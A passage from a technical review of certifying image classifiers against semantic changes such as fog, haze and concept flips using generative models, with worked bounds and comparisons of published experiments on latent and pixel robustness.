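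Their generator also contains a layer of concepts, each represented by a pair of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". Swapping the two numbers flips the concept in the generated image. They certify changes to the latent code by adding Gaussian noise to it, as before. They certify flips by flipping each concept at random with probability ρ, taking a vote over the classifier's predictions, and computing how many deliberate flips can be made without changing the result.

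With ρ = 0.2, smoothing flips a given concept in 20% of the samples. If an attacker flips it first, the concept states that made up that 20% now make up 80%, so each of those concept states becomes four times as likely. In the worst case, every sample with a wrong label is in one of those states, and a 12.5% share of wrong labels could rise to 50%. One flip is therefore certified only if the top label has a probability above 87.5%. With ρ = 0.1, the states become nine times as likely, and the requirement rises to 94.4%.

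Zhang and colleagues used two datasets. One has 200 bird species, for which the generator has 15 concepts, and the other, RIVAL-10, has ten broad classes and 18 concepts. They took all test images from the generators, kept only those on which both classifiers agreed, and used the shared prediction as the correct label. They drew 1,000 noise samples per image, used a 95% confidence level, and averaged the results over five sets of 200 images. In the table, each entry for birds gives the smoothed accuracy followed by the average certified radius. The radius is a distance for latent noise and a number of concepts for flips.

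| Noise | Birds, standard | Birds, concept bottleneck | RIVAL-10, radius for standard / bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, σ = 0.05 | 88.4%, 0.075 | 84.9%, 0.067 | 0.123 / 0.123 |
| Latent, σ = 0.10 | 81.7%, 0.103 | 77.2%, 0.092 | 0.246 / 0.246 |
| Latent, σ = 0.30 | 62.4%, 0.126 | 57.1%, 0.118 | 0.738 / 0.738 |
| Flips, ρ = 0.05 | 100%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Flips, ρ = 0.10 | 95.1%, 0.002 | 95.8%, 0.001 | 1.83 / 1.82 |

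On birds, the standard classifier did better under latent noise, and neither classifier had useful certificates for flips. The vote can be right without being certified, because the correct label only has to lead the others, while certifying a flip requires a probability near 95% or higher at these settings. The radii also exclude images that the vote got wrong or abstained on, and accuracy fell from 88% to 62% as the radii rose from 0.075 to 0.126.

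The latent radii on RIVAL-10 are all about 2.5σ, roughly the most that 1,000 samples can certify, so they do not show that the two classifiers are equally robust. Nearly every sample must have had the same label, and more samples might have revealed a difference between the classifiers. With five classes added that were similar to the existing ones, smoothed accuracy at ρ = 0.2 was 86% for the standard classifier and 89% for the concept bottleneck, and both had an average certificate of about 2.5 flips.

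As with separately certified paths, the two certificates do not cover a latent move combined with a flip.

### The vote needs to know the clean image

When noise is added directly to pixels, a deployed system can compute the vote that the certificate describes. Given the changed image x + d, the system adds noise δ and classifies x + d + δ. This is the vote, centred on d, that the theorem compares with the vote on the clean image.

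Latent smoothing with a conditional generator is different. The certificate compares votes over the images G(u + δ, x), all produced from the clean photograph x. The centre is u = 0 for the clean image and some other u for a changed one. But a camera in fog delivers only x̃ = G(u, x), not x or u. The system can apply random changes to what it has and take a vote over G(δ, x̃), which puts new fog on top of the existing fog. The certificate covers this vote only if

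G(δ, G(u, x)) = G(u + δ, x).

Nothing in the generator's usual training ensures this. If it learned to change only clear photographs, a foggy one is also an unfamiliar input.

Deterministic certificates avoid the problem because they cover the original classifier's prediction on x̃ itself. The system can therefore classify the image it receives without information about how that image was produced.

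For some changes defined by formulas, two steps do combine into one. Uniform haze, for example, replaces a share a of every pixel value with light grey. Applying a 40% haze twice leaves 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the original, so the total haze is 64% rather than 80%. The haze densities t = −ln(1 − a) do add, so two 40% layers with a density of 0.51 each have a total density of 1.02. A system can therefore add Gaussian noise to t on any image it receives. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, its vote is certified up to t = 1.16, a haze of 69%. This holds exactly only if pixel values are neither rounded nor clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

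In *TSS* (2021), Li and colleagues call such changes resolvable. Roughly, a change is resolvable if applying it with setting a and then setting b always gives the same result as applying it once with some setting γ(a, b), and γ is smooth enough for the noise calculation. Gaussian blur qualifies because the variances of successive blurs add, but rotation of a digital image does not, because each rotation averages neighbouring pixels. Turning an image by 10° and then 20° therefore leaves it blurrier than turning it once by 30°. For rotation, *TSS* certifies a grid of angles against pixel noise and checks that the certified pixel radius covers the angles in between.

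Changes such as defocus blur and pixelation are harder to treat this way. *GSmooth* (Hao and colleagues, 2022) trains an image-to-image network to imitate the change, and adds noise dimensions so that successive steps can be combined. The resulting guarantee covers the imitation, and extending it to the real corruption requires a bound on how much the network's output differs from the real corrupted image.

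Concept flips also combine exactly. Zhang and colleagues' proof uses the fact that flipping one set of concepts and then another equals a single set of flips, in which any concept flipped twice returns to its original state. In a generator without an image input, such as StyleGAN, latent moves add. In both cases, however, the system needs the concept layer or the latent code of the image it receives. The face and bird experiments used generated images, so this information was available.

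For other images, an encoder has to estimate the code, and its error reduces the certified radius. If a changed image comes from a code at distance d from the original code, and the encoder's estimate is off by at most e, the vote around the estimated code is certified to match the original vote when d + e < R. With R = 1.16 and e = 0.4, the certificate covers changes smaller than 0.76 instead of 1.16. This guarantee needs a limit on the encoder's error that holds for every changed image, not just on average.

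## What a latent certificate proves about real images

A latent certificate is a proof about generated images, none of which came from a camera. For the 50 km/h sign, a deterministic certificate establishes that, for one photograph x, one classifier f and one generator G with fixed weights,

f(G(z, x)) = f(x) for every allowed code z.

The car's owner wants a guarantee that f returns "50 km/h" for every photograph the camera could take of this sign in fog. The certificate provides that guarantee only if f(x) is the correct label and every such photograph is among the generated images.

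The certificate also works in only one direction, from the clear photograph to the foggy ones. Mangal and colleagues describe a system that checks each incoming image and accepts the prediction only if it can prove robustness within distance ε of that image. Because distance is the same in both directions, if an attacker moved the original by at most ε, the original lies in the ball around the incoming image and the classifier must give it the same label. A generator that adds fog may be unable to remove it, so a certificate computed from the foggy photograph might not cover the clear one.

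### Real changes that the generator cannot produce

A generator learns its changes from examples. Yuan and colleagues, who built GCert, studied this using synthetic pictures of a single square, which let them control the changes in the training set. The generator learned only the kinds of change in that set, and only up to the largest extent shown there, though it could fill in intermediate extents from a few examples.

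They also consider an attacker who opens the eyes in a photograph when the generator was trained only on images of closed eyes. They treat this threat as out of scope because a verification tool does not give users false confidence about properties it has not verified. Users can also retrain the generator to cover a new change, often with only a few dozen images.

This defence is convincing for omissions that users know about. Anyone can work out from a rotation formula which images the proof covers, but a generator's "fog" is whatever the network learned from its training examples. If all the foggy training photographs were taken by day, the certificate omits fog lit by headlights, and users can't tell this from the certificate.

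### Generated images that should have another label

Some allowed codes may also produce images whose correct label differs from that of x, and a pixel ball can contain such images too. A good classifier then fails verification because it gives the changed image its new label, or a bad one can pass because it keeps the old label.

Yuan and colleagues certified a network that predicts a steering angle from a view of the road. They considered only rain and fog, because rotating or shifting the view changes the correct angle. They proved that the steering decision stays the same for 61.7% of 500 images under the densest of three fog settings, and for 96.2% under the lightest.

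Even fog can remove the information that determines the label. If the densest allowed fog turns a 50 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign into the same grey rectangle, no classifier can be certified to label both signs correctly at every allowed fog density. Someone therefore has to look at the images and set the limit on the latent code so that it excludes those that people cannot read.

### Attributes that change together

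Moving a latent code often changes more than the intended attribute. Yuan and colleagues object that a path between two photographs of a face in different poses may also change the person's apparent gender, and that a path between an image and the same image rotated by 30° may pass through one rotated by 90°. A successful proof covers every image on the path, but the path may not contain the intended images, such as the same person with their head half turned.

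To check whether GCert's latent directions each change only one attribute, Yuan and colleagues drew the smallest rectangle around an object and tested, for example, whether shifting the object changed the rectangle's size or angle. Shifts, rotations and changes of size passed. The test could not distinguish shearing from rotation or resizing, because shearing changes both the rectangle's size and its angle. For eyes, hair and noses, the only evidence is example pictures.

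Perfect separation would create a different problem, because real changes often occur together. Fog comes with headlights, wet roads and weaker colours. A certificate for fog alone covers only scenes where everything else looks as it would on a clear day.

### The original and its reconstruction

A generator that does not take the photograph x as an input has to reconstruct it from a code z₀, and the reconstruction G(z₀) usually differs from x. If the photographed sign has a small sticker that the reconstruction leaves out, the certificate covers fog on a clean sign rather than on the real one.

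Running the classifier on x quickly shows whether x gets the same label as its reconstruction, but it doesn't check foggy photographs of the stickered sign. Adding the difference x − G(z₀) to every generated image would put x into the set, but it would also make the sticker appear at full contrast in dense fog. Conditional generators have less of this problem because they receive x directly, though their output for the central code may still differ from x.

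### Bridging the gap with a margin

A certificate can extend to real images if generated images come close enough to them. For a real changed image x̃, the residual is the L2 distance from x̃ to the nearest image that G produces from an allowed code. Suppose no real changed image has a residual above r.

Write s(x) for the classifier's list of scores, also called logits, and L for its Lipschitz constant. Let M be the smallest margin of the certified label c over any rival j, taken over all allowed codes. If the list of scores moves by a vector v, the margin changes by v_c − v_j, which is never larger in size than √2‖v‖₂. Comparing x̃ with its nearest generated image therefore gives

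s_c(x̃) − s_j(x̃) ≥ M − √2·L·r.

The real image keeps the label whenever

M > √2·L·r.

Suppose the road sign image has 12,288 pixel values, L = 1, and a verifier has proved a margin of at least 0.6 for every allowed code. If each real foggy photograph differs from its nearest generated image by half a brightness level (out of 255) per pixel value, r is 0.22 and the required margin is 0.31, so the label also holds for the real photographs. If they differ by five levels per value, r is 2.2 and the required margin is 3.1, so the certificate doesn't prove the label for them. A margin of 0.6 is enough for a residual r of up to 0.42, or about one brightness level per value.

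Multiplying all the scores by ten does not help, because L and M both grow tenfold. An ordinary network usually has a far larger L. In the example from Brau and colleagues, a pixel change of 0.07 eliminated a ResNet-56's margin of 10.2, so that network's L is at least 103. If the road-sign classifier had the same L, even half a brightness level per value would require a margin of about 32.

The inequality amounts to certifying a pixel ball of radius r around every generated image. A semantic certificate therefore applies to real photographs only when combined with a pixel certificate. This supports the view of Mangal and colleagues that norm-ball robustness is the basis for other kinds of robustness, though in a more specific sense. The generator accounts for the large, structured part of a change, and the pixel ball covers the remaining error.

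A verifier could also treat the remaining pixel error as an extra input and certify f(G(z, x) + e) for all allowed z and all ‖e‖₂ ≤ r. This would not need a global L, but adding 12,288 inputs to the eight in the code would lose the advantage of a short code.

### How large the residual is

Wong and Kolter measure this residual for their necessary subset property, but they report it as a mean squared error. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the error was 0.005 per pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to an L2 distance of √(0.005 × 3,072), or about 3.9. A classifier with L = 1 would then need a margin above 5.5 at every allowed code, which is equivalent to a pixel certificate of radius 3.9 around each generated image. The Lipschitz network in the example from Brau and colleagues certified a radius of about 0.24, which is too small by a factor of about 16.

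Pixel distance may exaggerate the problem. A generator could reproduce the fog perfectly and still have a large residual if the clear and foggy photographs are misaligned by one pixel, since moving a single thin stroke that far gives an L2 distance of 6.3. Such a shift may well have no effect on the classifier's label. The inequality is sufficient but not necessary for the label to hold.

The averages also understate what the bridge requires, because r has to bound the residual of every real changed image, including photographs not yet taken, whose residuals nobody can measure. If the largest residual among n randomly chosen test pairs is r, then with 95% confidence at most about 3/n of all such pairs exceed it, or 0.3% when n is 1,000. This holds only for new pairs from the same source as the test pairs, so it does not extend to a kind of fog absent from the collection.

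A search for the nearest generated image is conservative, because any allowed code it finds gives an upper bound on that pair's residual, even if a better code exists.

Wong and Kolter remark that norm balls have zero approximation error because they contain all possible observations, but this is true only when the ball itself defines the changes of interest. A pixel ball also has a residual when it is judged against real fog. For example, a haze that changes every value of the road-sign image by 0.1 lies an L2 distance of 4.4 outside the L-infinity ball of radius 0.06.

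### Equal latent distances, unequal changes

A certified latent radius does not indicate how much the image may change. For a small latent step d, the image moves by approximately Jd, where J is the generator's Jacobian, so the distance it moves is

√(dᵀJᵀJd).

In the two-pixel example used to explain GCert's directions, the latent step (1, 1) moved the pixels by (4, 0) and the step (1, −1) moved them by (0, 2). Both steps have length √2, so the image moves about 2.83 per unit of latent distance in the first direction and 1.41 in the second. A latent circle therefore becomes an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. In a real generator, J also varies between latent codes, so the same step can thicken the fog a lot in one photograph and hardly at all in another.

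The matrix JᵀJ is known as the pullback metric, because it measures latent steps by the distances they produce in the image. *Latent Space Oddity* (2017) extends it to decoders that output both a mean and a spread for every pixel. The expected metric is then

J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ,

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the mean and the spread. A step can therefore count as long merely because it changes how uncertain the decoder is. *Beyond Local Linearity* (2026) describes the pullback metric as a standard tool for studying latent spaces, and its volume element as a measure of distortion. In the example, the volume element is √8 × √2 = 4, so a small latent region covers four times its own area in pixel space.

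Reshaping the latent ball with the metric would make every direction allow the same amount of pixel change, but it would also bring back the pixel distance, under which moving a digit can count for more than turning a 1 into a 7. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) makes this point more generally with the metric JᵀAJ, where A measures distance between images. The latent space inherits the plain pixel distance if A is the identity matrix, and it inherits an ordinary classifier's weakness to adversarial changes if A comes from that classifier's features.

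### Why radii from two generators are not comparable

Suppose z₁ controls fog and z₂ controls darkness. Classifier A fails once z₁ exceeds 0.5, and classifier B fails once z₂ exceeds 0.4. Their certified radii are 0.5 and 0.4, so A appears more robust. Now define a second generator by

G′(w₁, w₂) = G(w₁, w₂/2).

It produces the same images, but B now fails only when w₂ exceeds 0.8. The radii become 0.5 and 0.8, so B appears more robust, although neither classifier has changed.

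Dividing each coordinate by the prior's spread, as Wong and Kolter do, cancels this rescaling but still does not give the radius a fixed meaning. Suppose one team trains a generator on haze of up to 40% and another on haze of up to 80%. The codes of both generators may follow the same Gaussian, in which case one unit stands for roughly twice as much haze in the second. The same classifier then gets about half the radius.

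Yuan and colleagues compare kinds of change using a different unit, the average pixel difference over only the pixels that changed, so that closing the eyes does not count as a small change just because most of the face stays the same. By this measure, even large geometric changes rarely altered a ResNet's face-recognition decision, while changes of style often did. But the measure gives the same value to a change of 0.5 in one pixel and a change of 0.5 in every pixel, so the ranking depends partly on the unit. A more comparable figure would be the share of real changed photographs, from a common set, that each certified region reproduces to within a stated residual.

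### Can a training penalty guarantee continuity?

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* claims more for GCert than a proof about generated images. It argues that the segment between two codes contains every image that the intended change produces, and no others. The argument rests on a continuity condition, which requires a constant C such that, for all codes z and z′,

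‖z − z′‖/C ≤ D(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C‖z − z′‖.

Here D is the semantic distance between two images. The paper calls it an implicit metric and gives no formula for it.

To achieve continuity, GCert adds a penalty during the generator's training. It picks two codes z₀ and z₁ and a random point z_λ = (1 − λ)z₀ + λz₁ between them, and penalises the distance

‖G(z_λ) − (1 − λ)G(z₀) − λG(z₁)‖.

(The printed formula has a different sign, which would pull the image at z₀ towards black. The surrounding explanation supports the version given here.)

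The paper states that this penalty guarantees the continuity condition. But training only reduces the penalty on average over random codes, so there could still be an abrupt change within a short stretch that is rarely sampled. Even without the penalty, any network made of linear layers and ReLUs satisfies the upper limit for pixel distance with some finite C, so the limit is informative only if C has a small, proven value. Yuan and colleagues estimated C from 10,000 inputs at between 2 for MNIST and 5 for CIFAR-10, but a sample can only show that C is at least that large.

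The lower limit is harder to satisfy, since it requires different codes to give different images. The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that the image always changes at some minimum rate as the code changes, which does not guarantee this. For example, a picture that rotates at a steady speed through 360° never stops changing, yet it ends where it began. GCert also relies on latent directions that leave part or all of the image unchanged. When the whole image stays the same, codes that differ only in such a direction violate the lower limit.

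### Missed images do not require duplicate codes

Even if the continuity condition holds, the segment may not contain every intended image. The paper argues that a missing image would require two different codes to produce the same output, and that continuity forbids this.

The one-pixel-wide stroke provides a counterexample when it moves two pixels to the right. Halfway through the move, the whole stroke should be in the middle column. A generator that fades the first image out while fading the last one in never produces a stroke there. It still meets the condition with C = √40, because every code gives a different image and the pixel distance between two images is exactly √40 times the distance between their codes.

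This generator also has a penalty of zero. At the halfway point, the penalty for the correct image would be √30, or about 5.5, because that image differs from a blend of the two faint strokes. The penalty therefore discourages realistic intermediate images when a change moves shapes. If the penalty were zero for every pair of codes, the generator would be a linear function of the code plus a constant, and all its intermediate images would be cross-fades. In practice, the original training loss counteracts this, and the digits in the paper's examples turn. The penalty is better suited to uniform haze, where the correct intermediate image is a blend.

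The paper's argument that the segment contains no unwanted images has a similar weakness. It assumes that an unwanted image would appear as a sudden jump, but a face's apparent gender can change gradually as the head turns.

The soundness claim is true under the paper's formal definition of a changed image as whatever G produces along the chosen direction. The segment then contains every changed image by definition, without assuming continuity. The argument does not establish the claim if "rotated image" means an image rotated by the usual formula.

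### What narrower bounds than DeepG's show

Yuan and colleagues also compared the range of values that each method allows for a pixel. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30° either way, the average range was 0.075 wide with GCert and 0.120 with DeepG. For shifts of up to four pixels, it was 0.087 and 0.144. They attribute the difference to GCert's precision.

Images missing from the generator's output would also narrow the range. When the stroke moves by two pixels, each pixel it crosses in the middle column goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so any valid range for that pixel must have a width of 1. The cross-fading generator keeps those pixels at 0 throughout, so their range has a width of 0. DeepG's bounds contain some slack, but the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from that slack and how much from images that GCert's generator leaves out.

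The paper's continuity test does not settle this either. Yuan and colleagues took pairs of images that differed by a known rotation or other geometric change, sampled codes between them, and checked that no generated image differed from an endpoint by more than the endpoints differed from each other. All 10,000 checks passed. The test can detect a generator that overshoots, but a generator that jumped straight from one endpoint to the other would also pass.

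A direct test would rotate the digits with the formula at many angles and check whether every pixel value falls within GCert's range. Values well outside that range would show that it leaves out some rotated images. One could also run the classifier on the rotated digits. GCert's average tolerance for four MNIST classifiers ranged from 41° to 90°. If the predicted label changed for even one digit rotated by the formula within that digit's certified range, this would show that the tolerance does not hold for real rotation.

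### Can a learned model define similarity?

Mangal and colleagues object more generally that nobody can formalise semantic similarity, so using a second network to judge it only moves the problem into that network. They call any certificate that relies on such a network unsound, because an attacker could fool both that network and the classifier at once.

A latent verifier can still be sound in the usual sense, because the stated set is exactly what G produces. But this set may not contain every image that people would regard as the same sign.

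An attacker who can edit pixels can almost always move an image outside the set that a latent certificate covers. If a judging network defines the set, the attacker has to find noise that both changes the classifier's label and makes the judge place the image outside the set. If a generator defines it, changing the label is usually enough, because almost any faint noise moves the image out of the set. For example, a code of eight numbers produces a set of at most eight dimensions among 12,288 pixel values. The latent certificate remains valid but offers no protection against such noise. Only a pixel ball around the generated images covers it, and only up to the ball's radius.

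The objection is weaker for changes caused by weather, because they aren't chosen to exploit the classifier's weak points. The generator may still be inaccurate, but its users can measure how closely it reproduces a representative sample of foggy photographs. A close match is statistical evidence that the certificate is relevant to real fog, even without a formal definition of similarity.

Wu and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as good as the generator, but argue that verification helps improve it. If a person inspects a counterexample and traces it to a flaw in the generator, the generator needs more training data in that region. They add that mismatches between specification and reality are common in formal verification, and that engineers in industry also repeatedly revise their specifications.

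This process can find bad images that the generator produces, but not real images that it fails to produce, because a missing image cannot appear as a counterexample. It also stops once the proof succeeds, which is when omissions matter most. Repairs may even make omissions more likely. Katz and colleagues, for example, shrank the allowed region when their runway images showed faults near its edge. Shrinking the region makes the proof easier, but may remove some real changes along with the faults.

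Finding omissions requires photographs that were not used in training. For each one, the team can search for the closest generated image, record the residual and run the classifier on the photograph itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such data may be costly to collect, since someone has to photograph the same street under different conditions, but they consider the cost justifiable where safety is critical.

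## Whether robustness to one set of changes carries over to another

A certificate covers only the images in its own perturbation set, so experiments are needed to find out whether a classifier that withstands one kind of change also withstands another. Researchers usually train several classifiers in different ways and test them all on the same changes. Some studies report how many images are certified and others report how many survive an attack, so their figures are not directly comparable.

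### Four training methods under a learned shear

Wu and colleagues used their verifier to compare four ways of training the same small MNIST classifier. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training images. Invariant risk minimization is designed to learn features that predict the label equally well in several groups of training data. Pixel-ball adversarial training uses the worst image it can find near each training image. Model-based augmentation uses images that a generator has altered. They tested the classifiers against a learned shear, and ran the verifier on the first 500 images that each classifier labelled correctly.

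| Training | Accuracy, original digits | Accuracy, generator's digits | Certified, radius 0.05 | Certified, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Pixel-ball adversarial | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Model-based augmentation | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Training against pixel changes improved robustness to shear, but less than model-based augmentation did. It closed 74% of the gap between ordinary training and model-based augmentation at radius 0.05, and 47% at radius 0.1. Some of this gain may come from the verifier, because networks that tolerate pixel noise are easier to certify, as Balunović and colleagues found with shifted digits. Training against pixel changes closed 32% of the gap in accuracy on the generator's digits, a measure that does not depend on a verifier.

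Invariant risk minimization was about as accurate as pixel-ball training but had half as many certificates at radius 0.1. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on changed images is a poor proxy for robustness. They may be right, but a certificate can be missing either because the verifier found a counterexample or because it ran out of time, and the table does not separate the two cases.

Chance may also explain some of the differences between methods. In another of the paper's experiments, an ordinary classifier of the same design had certificates for 76 of 100 images at radius 0.1, compared with 62.4% here. The table gives only one figure per method, and Le and Cao found that MNIST classifiers differing only in their random seed can have very different certified scores. The 11-point difference between pixel-ball and ordinary training at radius 0.1 is therefore weak evidence that the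 methods differ. The evidence that model-based augmentation improves accuracy is much stronger, since it leads the next best method by 17 points.

Model-based augmentation also had an advantage in this test because it trained on the same kind of change, apparently with the same generator. The results show that knowing the change in advance helps. The comparison did not include digits slanted by a formula or a person.

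### Pixel-robust classifiers against learned corruptions

Wong and Kolter used attacks to make a broader comparison on CIFAR-10. Their generator's twelve corruptions belong to three families: blur, weather and digital effects. They trained one classifier on the real corrupted images, one on random images from the generator, and one on the worst images a seven-step attack could find in the full latent ball of radius 28.

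For comparison, they tested an ordinary classifier, one trained with AugMix, a general-purpose augmentation method, and two published classifiers that other groups had trained against L2 and L-infinity pixel attacks. The last three columns of the table give the share of images that kept the correct label after a 50-step attack in the latent ball.

| Training | Clean | Twelve corruptions | Three unseen corruptions | Attack, radius 2.7 | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
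|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% | 39.5% | 34.4% | 16.8% |
| L2 pixel attacks | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| L-infinity pixel attacks | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Real corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Generator, random images | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
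| Generator, worst images | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

(The paper's text sets the 66% in the last row against 17.8% for training on real corrupted images. The 17.8% belongs to radius 10.2, and the figure for the same radius is 37.2%.)

As with shear, pixel robustness helps less as the changes grow. The L-infinity classifier closes 77% of the gap between ordinary training and worst-case generator training at radius 2.7, 68% at 3.9 and 30% at 10.2. This is probably because the smaller balls contain mostly blur and JPEG compression, which alter fine detail as pixel noise does, while fog, frost and snow lie further out.

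Pixel-robust classifiers also did better than the classifier trained on real corruptions at all three radii when an attacker chose the corruption. Without an attacker, they did far worse, scoring 71% to 74% against 88%. Which training transfers better therefore depends on whether one measures the worst case or the average.

The two generator-trained classifiers have an advantage in the attack columns, because the attacker searches the generator they trained on. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that training against a threat model should give the best results on it, and that robustness to one threat model may not carry over to another. They also warn that their AugMix classifier did worse than its published version. The pixel-robust classifiers came from elsewhere, so differences in training data and architecture may explain some of the gaps.

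### From the learned set to real changes

The columns for actual corruptions avoid this bias because the standard corruption software, not the generator, made those images. Training on the generator's images gave 90% accuracy on the twelve corruptions and on three that no classifier had trained on: Gaussian blur, spatter and changed saturation. Training on random images from the generator worked as well as training on the worst-case ones, so searching for worst cases did not improve accuracy here.

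These unseen corruptions are similar to the training ones. Each comes from one of the same three families, and Gaussian blur looks much like defocus blur. Wong and Kolter left out noise because it resembles the changes in a pixel ball. The L2 classifier, which was not trained on any corruptions, reached 82.8% on the unseen ones, close to the 85.0% of the classifier trained on twelve real corruptions. This result is the best evidence in the comparison that pixel robustness helps with changes that weren't anticipated.

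Training a classifier to cover a larger latent ball can make it less accurate on unseen corruptions. When Wong and Kolter trained classifiers for randomized smoothing, raising the latent noise scale from 1.22 to 3.19 increased certified accuracy at radius 3.9 from 15.3% to 39.4%, but accuracy on the three unseen corruptions fell from 83.9% to 65.0%, below that of the ordinary classifier.

Their lighting experiment, in which networks label the materials in a scene, separates the learned set from the real changes more sharply.

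| Training | Real test lightings | Attack, radius 7.35 | Attack, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2% | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| Real photographs in many lightings | 45.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Generator, random lightings | 41.5% | 35.5% | 24.7% |
| Generator, worst lightings | 41.7% | 39.4% | 35.4% |

Worst-case training on the generator gave the best result under attack through that generator, but training on real photographs worked better when the test images were also real. A team that judged classifiers only by latent attacks would therefore choose one that does 3.5 points worse on the lightings in the collection. The attack results would still matter to a team that expects harsher lighting than the collection contains, provided the generator's harsh lighting is realistic.

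### Latent robustness and accuracy on faces and buildings

Buzhinsky and colleagues found much less benefit from pixel robustness. They trained five small classifiers for each of three tasks: reading MNIST digits, predicting gender from CelebA faces, and telling bedrooms from church exteriors in LSUN photographs. They trained two of the five on images with visible Gaussian noise, a less compute-intensive substitute for training against attacks. This made the two classifiers more robust to pixel attacks, which had to alter an image much more to change its label.

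For each test image, they then searched for the shortest move in latent space that changed the label. The table gives distances averaged over 600 images. Pixel and latent distances are both L2 norms divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. The latent distances are for noise strength s = 1.

| Training | Faces: accuracy | Faces: pixel distance | Faces: latent distance | Scenes: accuracy | Scenes: pixel distance | Scenes: latent distance |
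|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the data | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.076 | 94.3% | 0.0025 | 0.068 |
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.091 | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.095 |
| Augmentation | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.085 | 97.5% | 0.0051 | 0.095 |
| Noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.084 | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.084 |
| Noise and augmentation | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.074 | 95.0% | 0.0192 | 0.090 |

On faces, training on noise multiplied the pixel distance by 3.5 compared with ordinary training but reduced the latent distance by 8%. Across the five face classifiers, latent distance correlates at 0.99 with accuracy and −0.34 with pixel distance. For scenes, the correlations are 0.71 and 0.16. Five classifiers is a small sample, but the face classifiers trained with augmentation and with noise make a useful comparison. They have nearly equal accuracies and latent distances, although one has over four times the other's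 pixel distance.

The results for scenes are less clear, and they neither establish a benefit at equal accuracy nor rule one out. The noise-trained classifiers have about the same accuracy as the one that saw the data once, and their latent distances are 23% and 33% longer. But they withstand every attack within a latent radius of 0.1 on a smaller share of images, 24% and 27% against 32%.

Part of the link with accuracy may be automatic, since an image that the classifier already mislabels has a latent distance of zero. That cannot explain much of the link, because the face classifiers differ by only 3 points in accuracy but by 23% in latent distance. The generators probably contribute more, because they learned from the same photographs as the classifiers and so produce images similar to those used to measure accuracy. The classifiers might rank differently if the generator produced snow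 or fog.

The shortest latent moves that fooled the noise-trained classifiers changed the image more than those that fooled the other classifiers, both in pixel distance and to the eye. Pixel robustness explains this, since a classifier that ignores faint changes forces the attacker towards latent directions that alter the image strongly. A latent radius does not measure this benefit.

On MNIST, Buzhinsky and colleagues found that pixel and latent robustness rose together. However, the latent changes were so large that they reached codes the generators were never trained on. All the distances come from attacks and may be overestimates. The classifiers were also small, with only about 300,000 parameters each.

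The difference from the corruption results probably comes from the kind of change. Blur and compression disturb an object's texture without changing the object, while moving through the latent space of a face generator changes the face itself. Tolerance of pixel noise helps little when the face is different.

### From semantic changes back to pixels

There is less evidence on whether robustness to semantic changes carries over to pixel changes. Wu and colleagues and Wong and Kolter compared their generator-trained classifiers on semantic changes, not on a pixel ball. The experiments of Buzhinsky and colleagues offer an indirect test, because conventional augmentation exposes a classifier to routine changes to whole images. Compared with ordinary training, augmentation increased the pixel distance by 26% on MNIST and 65% on scenes, but reduced it by 20% on faces. Training on noise increased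 it by 91% to 440%.

Augmentation could even make noise more harmful. On faces with heavy Gaussian noise, accuracy was 77.5% after ordinary training and 48.2%, no better than chance, after augmentation. A large gain would have been surprising, because semantic changes alter many pixels together and so don't train the classifier on noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel.

### Agreement between two kinds of semantic change

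Even two semantic threat models can give different estimates of the same model's robustness. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a ResNet-50 and a concept bottleneck built on it changed their predictions under random latent moves and random concept flips. On the bird images, a latent move limited to length 0.05 changed 27.1% of the ResNet's predictions and 31.4% of the bottleneck's, while a single concept flip changed 42.7% and 45.0%, respectively. The ResNet's predictions changed less often in all nine such comparisons on birds, but after correction for multiple tests, only the difference at five flips, 77.7% against 80.1%, was statistically significant.

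The models ranked differently under attack. When an attacker searched through the generator for the most damaging change, the concept bottleneck withstood latent moves better than the ResNet but concept flips worse. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which the bottleneck filters out irrelevant variation but gives the attacker named concepts to manipulate. Their latent certificates on birds had favoured the ResNet, so the ranking depended on how they measured robustness, even for latent moves alone. One reason may be that the certificates apply to a majority vote under noise.

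The result also depended on the choice of network. With ten similar classes added to RIVAL-10, the bottleneck changed its predictions less often under latent moves than the ResNet-50 did. When DenseNet-161 replaced ResNet-50, the bottleneck changed its predictions more often than the standard network, 10.0% against 6.7% at a noise limit of 0.3.

Both kinds of robustness fell when the classes were less distinct. On the original RIVAL-10 task, latent moves of up to 0.3 changed none of the ResNet's predictions, and five concept flips changed 0.7%. Adding five similar classes raised these rates to 10.1% and 13.8%. So an easy task can make a classifier look robust to both kinds of change even if robustness to one doesn't cause robustness to the other. The test also used only generated images on which both classifiers agreed, which removed many borderline cases.

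### Two claims about the pixel ball

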